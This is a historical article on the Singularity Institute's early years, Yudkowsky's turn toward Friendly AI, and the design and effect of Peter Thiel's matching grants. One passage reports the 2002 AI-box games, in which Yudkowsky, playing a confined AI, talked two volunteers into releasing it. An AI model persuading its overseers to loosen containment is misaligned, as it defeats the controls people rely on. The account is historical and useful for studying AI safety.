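# Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and the funding of the Singularity Institute before 2013

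## The Singularity Institute before its large donors

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American nonprofit that studied how people might create a machine more intelligent than themselves and how to ensure that it would do good. It began work in Georgia in 2000, moved to California in 2005 and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. In its early years, few scientists took an interest in the dangers it wrote about, and it relied on donations from individuals.

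Two technology investors became the institute's best-known backers. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who co-founded the payments company PayPal, first supported it in the winter of 2005–2006, when he matched others' donations up to $100,000. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists his private charity, the Thiel Foundation, among the contributors who have each given at least $500,000. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped develop the file-sharing program Kazaa and the internet telephone service Skype, began supporting the institute around 2009 and is on the same list. He later co-founded two other organisations concerned with threats to human survival, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

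Neither Peter Thiel nor Jaan Tallinn was involved with the Singularity Institute at the start. A married couple funded its first years, during which its founder came to reject his earlier view that a superhuman machine would naturally be good.

### The ideas behind the institute

The founders were transhumanists, who believed that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and limited intelligence. In the 1990s many people who shared this view talked on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group that discussed longer lives, molecular machines and thinking computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, got to know each other there after both had been on the list for several years.

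Much of the talk concerned the Singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than humans begin to drive technological change. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had used the word in this sense in 1993. The idea is that inventions come from intelligence, so once machines do the inventing, including of better machines, the pace of change no longer depends on human brains. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined it more briefly as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence" and proposed to reach it by building a "seed AI", a program just capable enough to understand and improve its own design. The improved version would be better at making improvements, and the cycle would repeat until the program was more intelligent than its makers.

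A seed AI that succeeded would become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Friendly AI was the institute's name for a superhuman AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. "Friendly" is capitalized as a technical term because it describes the AI's goals rather than its manners.

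### The founding in 2000

Yudkowsky, who was born in September 1979, wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the website Timelines. He produced a first design for a superhuman AI in 1998. In March 1999 he opened a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about, and invited them to pool their time, brains, influence and money. He published *The Plan to Singularity* on January 1, 2000, and sent it to that list, to the Extropians and to a third list of transhumanists.

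The money came from Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Sabine Atkins. They and Yudkowsky incorporated the institute in Georgia on 27 July 2000, and the institute later named all three as founders in an account of its history. Yudkowsky, then twenty, moved to Atlanta and was paid about $20,000 a year. By September he had marked large parts of his plan obsolete, partly because the institute now existed.

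The Institute's first purpose was to bring about superintelligence quickly. Yudkowsky recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008) that up to 2000 he wanted "a superintelligence, any superintelligence, as fast as possible". He had imagined a crash programme that would try every technique at once and share all its results. He thought haste was moral because people were dying whom a superintelligence might save, and because he feared that weapons built by molecular engineering would arrive first and wipe out humanity.

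### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Behind the haste lay an argument from 1997, which Yudkowsky reconstructed, with evident pain, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Either life has some meaning or it has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, namely zero. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and let *V(a)* be the value of an action *a* if it does. The expected value of the action is then

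*p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The second term is zero whatever one does, so it cannot affect a choice between two actions, and one may act as if life certainly had meaning. Humans have argued for millennia about what that meaning is without settling the question. By this reasoning, a superintelligence could settle it and would then do what is right. Anyone who objected that the machine might exterminate humanity was therefore claiming either that extermination was right, which nobody had reason to believe, or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong.

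The algebra is sound, and Yudkowsky later pointed out that it would work as well with 100 in place of zero. The problem is the argument's assumption that "right" is a property of the universe that any sufficiently clever mind would discover and then feel bound to obey. Yudkowsky had never stated or defended that assumption.

*That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) dates Yudkowsky's first doubt about his project to 2000. It occurred to him that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. They would have good reason to oppose his project and back a different one, and that conflict would already exist, whatever the truth about meaning turned out to be. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and "would probably prefer not to die, even if life were meaningless". Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism should get what he believes he is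 paying for, and his own rule of honesty forbade him to keep the problem quiet.

So he set out to design a "fallback morality", a set of goals that programmers would write into the machine in case it found none by reasoning. He expected this to be a small fix. But he had never tried to specify good behaviour in terms a programmer could use, and as he worked through the details he got better at the problem and found morality less mysterious.

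For a while, Yudkowsky held his old view alongside the new one. In 2001 he described Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely case that life was meaningless, and he gradually lost confidence in the 1997 argument. He dropped the idea of an open crash programme but still planned to start writing code as soon as the institute had enough money.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that this ended when he was trying to write a science-fiction story. The plot needed a mindless physical effect that forced events towards a fixed outcome. He already had two other examples of processes that reach improbable results, human intelligence and natural selection, and he saw that all three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. On this picture, an AI has a model that predicts what each action will lead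 to and a separate function that ranks the outcomes. Improving the model makes the AI better at getting what the function ranks highest, but does not change the ranking. A very intelligent machine could therefore pursue any goal, and would have a good one only if somebody had given it one.

Yudkowsky then asked what his own 1997 design would have done. He concluded that, as far as it was coherent, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and wiped out humanity in the process. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates this to late 2002 and reports that, as a result, he decided to stop and to admit that he was not ready to write code. He compared his earlier plan to building a gun, loading it and pointing it at his own head.

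Others who accepted the danger objected to the delay. In a comment on that essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, called the strategy risky. He argued that a theory of friendliness developed without a concrete AGI design would probably miss something important, and that it would take longer to finish than somebody else's AGI. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome first. They disagreed partly about how much one can learn about safety before having a machine to study, which nobody could settle in 2008.

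The institute's mission changed from making artificial intelligence to making it friendly. The Atkinses were understanding about this.

### Dating the change

These recollections all date from 2008, and in them Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. Documents from the time are better evidence, and there are many of them for the first part of the change.

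The institute obtained tax-exempt status in April 2001. In the announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky listed Friendly AI as one of three subjects the institute was analysing and said it had begun to press the idea on other AI projects. On 18 April, ten days after opening for donations, the institute released a long draft paper on Friendly AI. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, followed on 15 June. In its abstract, Yudkowsky asked whether the creation of a superhuman mind "will benefit the world", a question the 1997 argument had dismissed, and offered a design for one that would. Guidelines on Friendly AI for other developers came out the same week.

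The institute's tax returns are consistent with this. An American charity must state its main purpose each year on a public form, and according to Timelines, the institute gave its purpose for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" was therefore in the official purpose well before Thiel's first matching campaign opened on 20 December 2005, by which time the 2001 paper had been public for four and a half years. The returns do not prove that the founders thought in these terms in July 2000, because a charity completes the form after the year has ended.

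The second part of the change, the decision in late 2002 to hold off building anything, left less evidence. In July 2001 the institute had launched Flare, a new programming language for the work, and it cancelled Flare in 2003. That April Yudkowsky told supporters that he needed an executive director and some "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to write a book on rational thinking to attract them. This is consistent with Yudkowsky having decided that he was not ready to start coding an AI and looking for people to think with, though a shortage of money would also explain much of it.

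Yudkowsky had also begun to test the popular idea that a superhuman AI could be kept safe by sealing it off from the world. In March and July 2002 he played a confined AI in conversations with two volunteers, each of whom had the power to let it out, and both did. Two games with willing opponents are weak evidence about real machines, but they show that he now worried about whether such an AI could be contained. His 2004 paper "Collective Volition", later called "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", addressed what goals an AI should have. It proposed that a Friendly AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

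A donor who did some reading in 2005 could therefore have learned that the institute meant to build a superhuman AI, and that it regarded such an AI as dangerous unless someone gave it the right goals. The 2001 announcement stated that the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity", and the purpose on its tax form still began with the word "create". The donor could not yet have read Yudkowsky's full confession that his original plan would have killed everyone, since those essays appeared in September 2008, after Thiel's first gift but before Tallinn's.

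### A small organisation moves west

The institute stayed very small during this period. Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor with no connection to the institute, reviewed its tax returns from 2002 onwards in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He found that the institute paid its grants from 2002 to 2004 to Yudkowsky for research on artificial intelligence, and that it ended 2004 with a balance of about $32,400. Donations began to rise markedly only in 2006.

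The Singularity Institute's lack of money partly explains its focus on AI. In a December 2002 message, quoted in a reader's comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would also like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but that it would need at least a hundred million dollars a year to begin. AI was the route to the Singularity that a few people could work on with almost no money.

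Tyler Emerson, whose field was nonprofit management and fundraising, became the institute's executive director in March 2004. Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, became advocacy director a month later. In *The SIAI Voice*, a bulletin for supporters, Emerson (2004) presented the institute as "a nonprofit and community for humane AI research". That summer the institute launched a website on the ethics of AI two days before the release of the film *I, Robot*, hoping to attract some of its audience. A supporter set up a Canadian branch so that Canadians could make tax-deductible donations. An appeal to fund fellowships raised $35,000 from July to October, according to the encyclopedia article *Singularity Institute* (2011). The institute had less than that in hand at the end of the year.

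On 2 February 2005 it left the Atlanta area for the San Francisco Bay Area, where the technology investors were.

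## How Peter Thiel's matching grants worked

Peter Thiel and Eliezer Yudkowsky met in 2005 at a dinner of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, according to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. By 20 December that year, the Singularity Institute was running a campaign under Thiel's name.

That campaign used a matching grant, a pledge to give one dollar for each dollar others give, up to a stated limit. Thiel backed a larger match in 2007 and offered a third, on different terms, in 2010.

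### The $100,000 match of 2006

If other people give *D* dollars and the limit of the match is *M*, the charity receives

*D* + min(*D*, *M*),

where min(*D*, *M*) is the smaller of the two amounts. In Thiel's first match *M* was $100,000. Had others given $60,000, the institute would have received $120,000. At $100,000 it would have received $200,000. Beyond that point each further dollar added only itself, so $130,000 from others would have brought the total to $230,000.

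The "2006 $100,000 Singularity Challenge" closed on 19 February 2006, and Timelines records that donors used up the whole match. The institute therefore took in at least $200,000, about six times its balance at the end of 2004. Its 2004 appeal for fellowships had raised $35,000 in about three months. This time, donors other than Thiel gave almost three times as much in two months.

The match may not explain the difference. The institute had moved to a region full of technology money, and a well-known investor's public backing could attract donors by itself. Thiel also joined its board of advisers on 13 February, six days before the campaign closed. The institute later ran matching campaigns of similar size without him, including one that opened in December 2010. It was much better known by then, so those campaigns are a poor guide to how much of the money in 2006 came from the matching offer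 and how much from his endorsement.

### The $400,000 challenge of 2007

In May 2007 the institute opened a challenge four times as large. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* relayed an announcement from "Tyler", presumably the executive director Tyler Emerson, of a $400,000 online challenge backed by Thiel. The money was to pay for a long-term research programme on "safe, stable self-improving systems". The institute released a ten-minute promotional video at the same time.

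Thiel provided only part of the matching fund. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a post on the longevity research blog Fight Aging!, quoted a passage from the appeal in which a donor pledged $200,000, plus another $50,000 if others matched half of the challenge within the first 45 days. The post did not name the donor but introduced the appeal as a challenge that Thiel had funded, so the donor was almost certainly Thiel. His $200,000 was half of the matching fund, and the institute thanked its "matching fund donors" in the plural.

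The extra $50,000 was payable all at once, and only if gifts from others reached $200,000 within the 45 days, whereas an ordinary match adds a dollar for every dollar given, whenever it arrives. A donor whose $1,000 carried the total past $200,000 in time would have brought in the full $50,000 on top of the ordinary match, but someone who gave $1,000 when the total stood at $90,000 could not know whether it would help release the bonus.

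It is unclear how much the challenge raised. Two people discussed it from memory on an online forum in 2011, four years after the challenge, and gave different accounts. One recalled that it had not reached halfway by its deadline, which would mean less than $200,000. The other recalled about $270,000. Both could be right if some gifts came in after the deadline.

The institute's tax returns allow a partial check. In *SIAI*, Brandon Reinhart listed three large gifts for 2007: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Thiel's gift was well below the $200,000 he had pledged, which is consistent with the challenge falling short. If Thiel, who had supplied half of the matching fund, paid half of each matched dollar, his gift would correspond to $250,000 from other donors, which is closer to the higher recollection.

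This estimate is uncertain because the institute may have divided the cost among its matching donors in some other way, and Thiel may have paid part of his share in 2008. The figures may also understate the gifts. In an earlier draft of his analysis, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), Reinhart explained that the 2009 return disclosed "excess donations" for 2006 to 2009, which may be only the part of each gift above a limit in the tax rules.

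The person who remembered the challenge as less than half filled also guessed that Thiel had used it to judge how much popular support the institute had, and that the poor result probably reduced his later donations. The later figures give little evidence for this guess. In February 2011 the institute's staff told GiveWell (2011), an American charity evaluator, that the institute's income for the past year was $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. His contribution was twice the amount in the returns for 2007. Thiel may have held back in 2008 or 2009, but any disappointment had passed by 2010.

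### The Breakthrough Philanthropy evening of 2010

Thiel changed the design for his third match. The institute was now one of eight charities, and the limit applied to each donor rather than to the whole campaign.

The Thiel Foundation invited wealthy people from Silicon Valley to an evening called "Breakthrough Philanthropy" at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Some accounts place it in November 2010, but the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre that presented there, dated it to 7 December. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*, written the next day, listed the other participants as the Foresight Institute, Humanity Plus, the Seasteading Institute, the SENS Foundation, Singularity University and the X Prize Foundation. Their aims ranged from cheaper genome sequencing to independent cities on the ocean.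 Each charity had about five minutes to present.

The foundation then offered to match whatever each guest gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 for each charity. If guest *i* gave the institute *g*ᵢ dollars, that guest's gift was worth

*g*ᵢ + min(*g*ᵢ, $1,000),

and the institute received the sum of these amounts over all the guests. One guest who gave $5,000 would bring in $1,000 from Thiel. Five guests who gave $1,000 each would bring in $5,000. In 2006, by contrast, it had made no difference to the match whether $5,000 came from one person or from five. The new terms rewarded the institute for the number of people it persuaded.

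Xconomy's reporter estimated that 200 people attended. If each had given $1,000 to each of the eight charities, Thiel would have owed a maximum of $1.6 million, including $200,000 to the Singularity Institute. The Santa Fe Institute put the audience at about 300, which would raise those maximums to $2.4 million and $300,000. Few fundraising events persuade every guest to give, let alone to give to every charity that presents.

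Fight Aging!'s *$500,000 for the SENS Foundation from the Breakthrough Philanthropy Meeting* reported that another of the charities, the SENS Foundation, which works on reversing ageing, received $500,000. If it all came through the match, 250 guests must have given the foundation $1,000 each, which is more people than Xconomy's reporter thought were in the room. Some of the money probably came as larger gifts outside the terms of the match. An account quoted by the blog suggested that the evening was more about contact between the organisations than about raising money.

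With eight charities in one room, a gift to one could also replace a gift to another. Fight Aging! had described the problem in friendly terms in 2007, calling the Singularity Institute the closest thing to a competitor of the Methuselah Foundation, a longevity charity. The two shared major donors and looked for money in the same places. A guest who gave the Singularity Institute $1,000 they had meant to give the SENS Foundation would have helped the institute without increasing the total donated.

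### How much a match really adds

A campaign that brings in $200,000 has not necessarily made a charity $200,000 richer. To find the gain, one has to compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. Let *D*₀ be the amount that others would have given without a match, and let *G* be the amount that the matching donor would have given anyway. The gain is then

*D* + min(*D*, *M*) − *D*₀ − *G*.

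Neither *D*₀ nor *G* appears in any set of accounts. Experiments can give some idea of *D*₀, because researchers can offer a match to some people and not to others. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), the economists Dean Karlan and John List worked with a liberal political nonprofit in the United States that sent letters to 50,083 previous donors. A random third received an ordinary request, and the others were offered a match of one, two or three dollars for each dollar they gave. The offer raised the share of people who gave by 22%, from about 1.8% to 2.2%, and the money raised per letter by 19%, not counting the matching money. Offers of two or three dollars worked no better than an offer of one.

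If Thiel's match in 2006 had the same effect, other donors would have given about $84,000 without it, so it raised about $16,000 of their $100,000. The institute's total gain from the match also depends on *G*. It gained $116,000 if Thiel would have given nothing without a match, and $16,000 if he would have given the full $100,000 anyway. The 19% comes from letters to past supporters of an established organisation, and a small group hearing of its first famous backer may have responded much more strongly. Even then, the total gain would still depend heavily on the unknown value of *G*.

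GiveWell has criticised matching campaigns, arguing that the large donor would usually have given the money to the same charity anyway, so small donors who think they are doubling their gifts are mistaken. It advises people not to let a match affect where they give.

The institute's own supporters raised the same objection. In the summer of 2011, the institute offered to match gifts up to $125,000 with money from a group of regular donors. One forum reader asked what those donors would do with the money if the campaign failed, since they could still give it to the institute afterwards unless they had agreed to spend it on something else.

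One of the backers replied with almost exactly such a plan. They had pledged $1,100. If the campaign reached its full target, they would give all of it and their employer would match it. If it reached only 80%, they would give 80% and spend the rest on a party they would not otherwise have held. The plan was explicitly not binding, but it shows that a genuine match requires the donor to have another use for the money and to actually spend it that way when others do not give.

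Another reader argued that a rational donor could sincerely have such a plan. Suppose a donor values *x* dollars reaching the institute at the cube root of *x*, because early dollars do more good than later ones, and values each dollar spent on anything else at a constant rate. Without a match, the donor gives until another dollar to the institute is worth no more than a dollar spent elsewhere. If each of the donor's dollars brings in a second dollar from somebody else, a gift of *x* is worth the cube root of 2*x*, and the donor's best gift is √2 times as large as before, or about 41% larger. The donor gives the extra money only if others give too. The exact figure depends on the cube root, but the argument requires only that returns diminish slowly enough.

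A genuine match can leave a charity with less money, however. Suppose a donor is willing to give $100,000 outright but offers it as a match, and others give $60,000 instead of the $50,000 they would have given without the offer. The charity receives $120,000 instead of $150,000, because the donor keeps $40,000 and the offer raises other people's gifts by only $10,000.

Thiel may have given $125,000 to the 2007 challenge after pledging $200,000. If so, his condition was probably real, and those who gave in response drew out money that he would otherwise have kept. But the institute may also have lost up to $75,000 that he would have been willing to give unconditionally. Which is closer to the truth depends on what Thiel would have done without a campaign, and he does not appear to have discussed it.

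### The public support test

The institute also had a tax reason to want small gifts. American law divides tax-exempt charities into public charities and private foundations. A private foundation typically gets its money from one person or family. It pays tax on its investment income and faces stricter rules on its dealings and lower limits on what its donors may deduct. To stay a public charity, an organisation like the institute must get a minimum share of its income from a broad base of donors, a requirement called the public support test.

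The US Internal Revenue Service measures this over the current year and the four before it. Each donor's gifts count in full towards the charity's total support, but they count as public support only up to 2% of that total. Grants from government bodies and most other public charities are exempt from this limit. The charity passes if public support is at least one third of the total. If the share is between 10% and one third, the charity can still qualify by showing that it is set up to attract public support and actively seeks it.

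In an invented example, one donor gives a charity $1,000,000 over the five years, three others give $200,000 each, and many small donors give $900,000 between them. The total is $2,500,000, so the limit is $50,000 per donor. The four large donors gave $1,600,000, but only $200,000 of it counts. With the $900,000 in small gifts, public support is $1,100,000, or 44% of the total. The table compares this with a charity that has the same large donors but only $300,000 in small gifts.

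| | With $900,000 in small gifts | With $300,000 in small gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from four large donors | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Total support | $2,500,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Limit for each donor (2%) | $50,000 | $38,000 |
| Amount counted from large donors | $200,000 | $152,000 |
| Public support | $1,100,000 | $452,000 |
| Share of total | 44% | about 24% |

The charity with fewer small gifts falls below one third. To see how much it would need, let *S* be the small gifts and *L* the large ones. Public support is *S* + 4 × 0.02 × (*S* + *L*), and this has to be at least (*S* + *L*)/3. Rearranging gives

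*L* ≤ 2.95 × *S*, approximately.

With $1,600,000 in large gifts, the charity needs about $543,000 in small ones. Each further dollar from a small donor lets the charity accept almost three more from large donors. A small gift can therefore be worth more to a charity than its face value, but only if the charity is near the threshold and its large donors have more to give.

The institute was in that position. During the 2011 appeal, a supporter reposted the institute's own explanation of the rule, in which it warned that it was "running short on public support". It told readers that small donations allowed it to accept more from its major supporters. (The explanation gave the measuring period as four years, which had been the rule until 2008.)

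ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of figures from the institute's tax returns, lists $756,002 in contributions for 2010. Two per cent of that is about $15,100. If 2010 had been the whole measuring period, only that much of a $250,000 gift from Thiel would have counted as public support, and the other $235,000 or so would have counted against the institute. Using a five-year period raises the dollar limit but doesn't help much when a donor gives large sums every year.

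Reinhart reached a similar conclusion from the returns in 2011 without considering the tax rule. He had expected many enthusiasts giving small amounts, but found that Thiel and a few others supplied most of the money. In his draft he warned that losing any major donor would force the institute to cut its services, and he wanted its budget to outgrow any one person's annual gift. He also noted that the donor base had been broadening.

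The form of Thiel's support mattered for the public support test. If a charity's only income is an outright grant of $100,000 from one person, its public support is 2%. If the same person offers the $100,000 as a match and small donors meet it in full, the charity has $200,000, of which the matching donor's part counts for $4,000 and the small gifts for $100,000, so its public support is 52%. A successful match brings in the small gifts that the charity needs in order to accept the large one. The 2010 limit of $1,000 a guest had the same advantage, because it meant the institute could gain more from many modest gifts than from a few large ones. This does not prove that Thiel chose his terms with the test in mind.

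For its summer 2011 campaign, the institute spread the matching fund itself among nineteen named backers, an average of less than $7,000 each. Contributions in 2010 and 2011 came to about $1.42 million, so the limit for a single donor over five years was at least $28,000. Most of the backers' money could therefore count as public support, along with the gifts it matched. The exceptions were probably Zahra and Cartmell, who were both on the list again and whose 2007 gifts already exceeded the likely limit.

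## What Thiel said he was funding in the 2000s

Thiel gave his fullest account of why he supported the institute in an interview with Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, between sessions of the second Singularity Summit in September 2007. Reason published it as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists Thiel, the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the founders of the Summit, an annual public conference. Thiel also gave talks at several Summits, published a long essay on investment and catastrophe in 2008, and spoke at his charity evening in 2010. He said much more about technology and the economy than about the institute's own work.

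### Causes without a market

When Bailey asked why he supported the institute, Thiel called it "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He said he generally looked for worthwhile causes that no market would pay for. Some projects would spread their benefits thinly across all of humanity while a few people bore the costs. Others would take 20, 30 or 40 years, too long for a company that needs a return. Governments and universities could wait that long, but Thiel thought they avoided work that was too unconventional or that suited no political agenda. He considered such areas "probably systematically underfunded" and agreed that the institute was a great example.

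He told Bailey that research on radical life extension was similarly underfunded. In 2006 he had pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, 35 times the limit of his first matching donation to the Singularity Institute. In a September 2006 statement, quoted in a 2012 copy of Wikipedia's article on him, Thiel said he was backing the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey because de Grey's approach would speed up the science enough to help many people already alive.

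The same article dates his first pledge to the Seasteading Institute, $500,000, to April 2008. The institute planned ocean communities that would try out new political and legal systems, and Thiel supported it for political reasons. Cato Unbound (2009), an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, summarised an essay in which he described a "deadly race" between politics and technology and argued that libertarians should use technology to escape politics, since they were unlikely to win at it. The Wikipedia copy and Cavanaugh (2011), who interviewed him for Reason in October 2010, also listed among his causes the new Thiel Fellowship, which offered twenty people under twenty $100,000 each to leave college and start businesses.

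The Singularity Institute was therefore one of several long-term projects, and in 2006 and 2007 it was a much smaller commitment than life extension.

### Betting on survival

Thiel's talk at the 2007 Summit was called "Financial markets and the Singularity". According to WIRED's *Peter Thiel Explains How to Invest in the Singularity* (2007), he told the audience that the Singularity would either bring "the biggest boom ever" or probably blow up the whole world. He said investors could do nothing about the second possibility. Gold hidden somewhere remote would be useless if there was nothing left to buy, and humans or robots would probably have taken it anyway. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) quotes him saying in a video of the talk that people who correctly predict the end of the world "will still not make a lot of money".

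Thiel concluded that investors had to bet on the good outcome, and he thought they had been doing so for decades without quite knowing it. He interpreted the Japanese boom of the 1980s and the internet boom of the 1990s as bets on the Singularity, or on proxies for it such as globalisation. Those bets had been wrong, but he thought that either one boom would turn out to be real or the world would end.

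Thiel developed the argument in his 2008 essay "The Optimistic Thought Experiment", with a numerical example. Suppose a share will be worth *V* = $100 if civilisation comes through and nothing if it does not, and that the probability *p* of coming through is one in ten. The expected value of the share is

*p* × *V* = 0.1 × $100 = $10.

But the share is worth $100 in every future where investors survive. Someone who paid $50 for it would have paid five times its expected value, but would double their money in each of those futures. Thiel asked whether it might make sense to pay any price up to $100.

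The argument depends heavily on *p*. If civilisation has a 98% chance of surviving, the expected value is $98, and ignoring the danger changes the price by only $2. Thiel evidently thought the danger was larger than that. *Peter Thiel’s Optimistic Thought Experiment* (2008), a blog post with excerpts from the essay, includes his definition of a "secular apocalypse" as a world where capitalism fails. The definition covered both wars and crises that destroy free markets and the self-destruction of humanity, "most likely through a runaway technological disaster". Elsewhere in the essay, he listed "murderous robots", engineered viruses and nuclear bombs in terrorists' briefcases among the possible causes.

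The example also suggests why work on preventing catastrophe might need donations. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the expected value of the share to $20, but its value in the futures where investors survive is still $100. An investor who considers only those futures has no financial reason to pay for the improvement, though everyone would benefit from it. Safety research would then be an extreme case of the underfunded work that Thiel had described to Bailey. But he made the two arguments on separate occasions and may not have connected them.

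### From rapid change to stagnation

Thiel still described information technology and biotechnology as accelerating when he talked to Bailey in 2007. He defined the Singularity as a point where change comes so fast that people can no longer extrapolate from the past. He was less certain than the institute about how it would happen, and said it might come from computers, enhanced human intelligence, biotechnology or nanotechnology. He thought the hopes for AI might be "deferred by centuries" if computer chips stopped improving.

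Thiel also declined to give a probability for the Singularity, because it would happen only once and nobody could run an experiment. He compared it to a communist revolution as seen from the early twentieth century, when nobody could have calculated the odds but people would have been wise to worry.

Two years later, he was mainly worried that change would come too slowly. At the 2009 Summit in New York, he began his talk "Macroeconomics and singularity" by asking the audience which of seven threats concerned them. Notaro (2009) recalled in *Singularity Summit Coverage* that the list included unfriendly robots, bioterrorism, a totalitarian world state and the Singularity not happening soon enough. A blogger for The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, estimated that 10% of the audience raised their hands for robots killing humans and 30% for a Singularity that took too long,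 which also drew laughter and applause. Thiel said the slow Singularity was perhaps the most dangerous threat.

Thiel argued that every loan is a claim on the future, and that borrowers as a group can repay more easily if the economy grows. Forecasters were assuming that new technology would keep making workers more productive. If it did not, some loans could not be repaid, and the result would be a credit crisis like the one that had just occurred. He cited American real wages, which he said had not risen since 1973, as evidence that technology had disappointed. He concluded that global stability depended on a "Good Singularity".

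A reader of the New Atlantis post disputed the evidence, arguing that total pay had risen dramatically when health insurance and other benefits were counted along with wages. Thiel had also said that Americans worked many more hours than before, but the reader's figures showed a fall from 1,888 hours a year in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008.

The blogger had a different objection and raised part of it from the audience, asking Thiel what would happen when growth reached its limits. Thiel answered that there might be another collapse, which people would have to deal with then. The blogger later wondered why it was so important to speed up innovation if a collapse would come anyway. Thiel could have replied that a richer society would cope better, but neither account of the session records him saying so.

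By 2011 this had become one of his main themes. George Packer's *No Death, No Taxes* (2011), a profile in the New Yorker, quotes his complaint that "you have dizzying change where there's no progress". His venture-capital firm, Founders Fund, complained in its manifesto that people had wanted flying cars and got 140 characters, then the maximum length of a Twitter message.

Thiel's argument about stagnation came too late to explain why he first gave to the institute. Parloff (2014), in *Peter Thiel disagrees with you*, a profile for Fortune, says he began making it publicly in about 2008, after the matches of 2006 and 2007. In the 2007 interview he did make a narrower complaint, that government interference was holding back research on ageing. The stagnation argument fits his later gifts better.

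In his speech at the 2010 charity evening, Thiel linked his interest in unpopular causes to a distinction between two kinds of technology. Xconomy reported that he called technologies "extensive" if they copy things that already work and "intensive" if they make the best things "qualitatively and dramatically better". Building a second factory like the first would be extensive, while inventing a machine that made the factory unnecessary would be intensive. He presented all eight charities as working on the intensive kind and admitted that their plans might sound "really weird and really strange" to outsiders. He explained that anything that has never been done before will seem weird.

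If progress depends on intensive technology and most funders avoid what seems weird, progress will slow, and a donor who does not mind looking foolish can do unusual good. A project's strangeness can be a sign that other funders have overlooked it, but bad ideas also seem weird, so the donor still has to judge which strange projects will work. In judging the institute, Thiel relied on his opinion that its people were very clever and its problem important.

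### What the institute told donors

The 2007 appeal, as Fight Aging! quoted it, began with a prediction that humanity would probably create a powerful artificial intelligence in the coming decades. The institute existed to confront "the opportunity and the risk". A donor could reasonably have read the phrase "safe, stable self-improving systems" in the Boing Boing announcement as a plan to build such systems, with safety as one of the requirements.

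Other descriptions from that year put more weight on safety. The institute's August 2007 invitation, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, described the institute as an organisation "for the study of safe advanced AI". In the same message its director, Tyler Emerson, said that people had "temporary but powerful leverage to influence the outcome". Bailey went further in his introduction to the Reason interview, writing that the institute took it for granted that accelerating information technology would produce minds superior to human ones, and that its chief goal was to make sure they would be friendly.

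The appeal also quotes the donor who pledged $200,000, almost certainly Thiel, in what is probably his most direct statement on the subject. The donor wrote that the ideas of a singularity scenario and Friendly AI were "powerful, but more importantly, relevant now", and supported the institute for its "unique contributions to these critical areas of knowledge". If these were Thiel's words, he knew by May 2007 that the institute had a distinct idea about safety, and he gave it as a reason to donate. But charities often draft such endorsements for their donors, so the institute may have helped write this one.

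### Building AGI or making it safe

All this could mean that Thiel was paying for the construction of AGI. Fight Aging!'s *An Interview With Peter Thiel*, a sympathetic comment on the Reason interview, described his gifts to the institute as money for the "development of general artificial intelligence". His fear of a slow Singularity and his advice to Bailey that people should "hit the accelerator really hard" also support this reading.

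The other reading is that he was paying to make AGI safe. He told Bailey that he valued "making sure the technology arc is positive rather than negative", and that people had to choose which technologies to foster and which to be more careful about. In 2009 he called for a good Singularity, not just an early one. The institute would also have been an odd choice for someone who only wanted AGI quickly, since Yudkowsky had put off writing an AGI.

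Some of his remarks fit both readings. At the end of the 2009 Summit he shared a panel with Yudkowsky and de Grey, and the moderator asked when each had realised he wanted to change the world. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel answered that he had wanted to be an entrepreneur since he was young, and that once he found out about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Saving the world could mean bringing the Singularity about or preventing it from going wrong.

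The aims of building AGI and making it safe were hard to separate because the institute planned to build a Friendly AI, an AGI that would be safe. Yudkowsky believed that good goals had to be part of the design, so research on those goals was also research on how to build the machine. Donors who wanted AGI and donors who feared it could therefore respond to the same appeal and agree on how the institute should spend the money that year.

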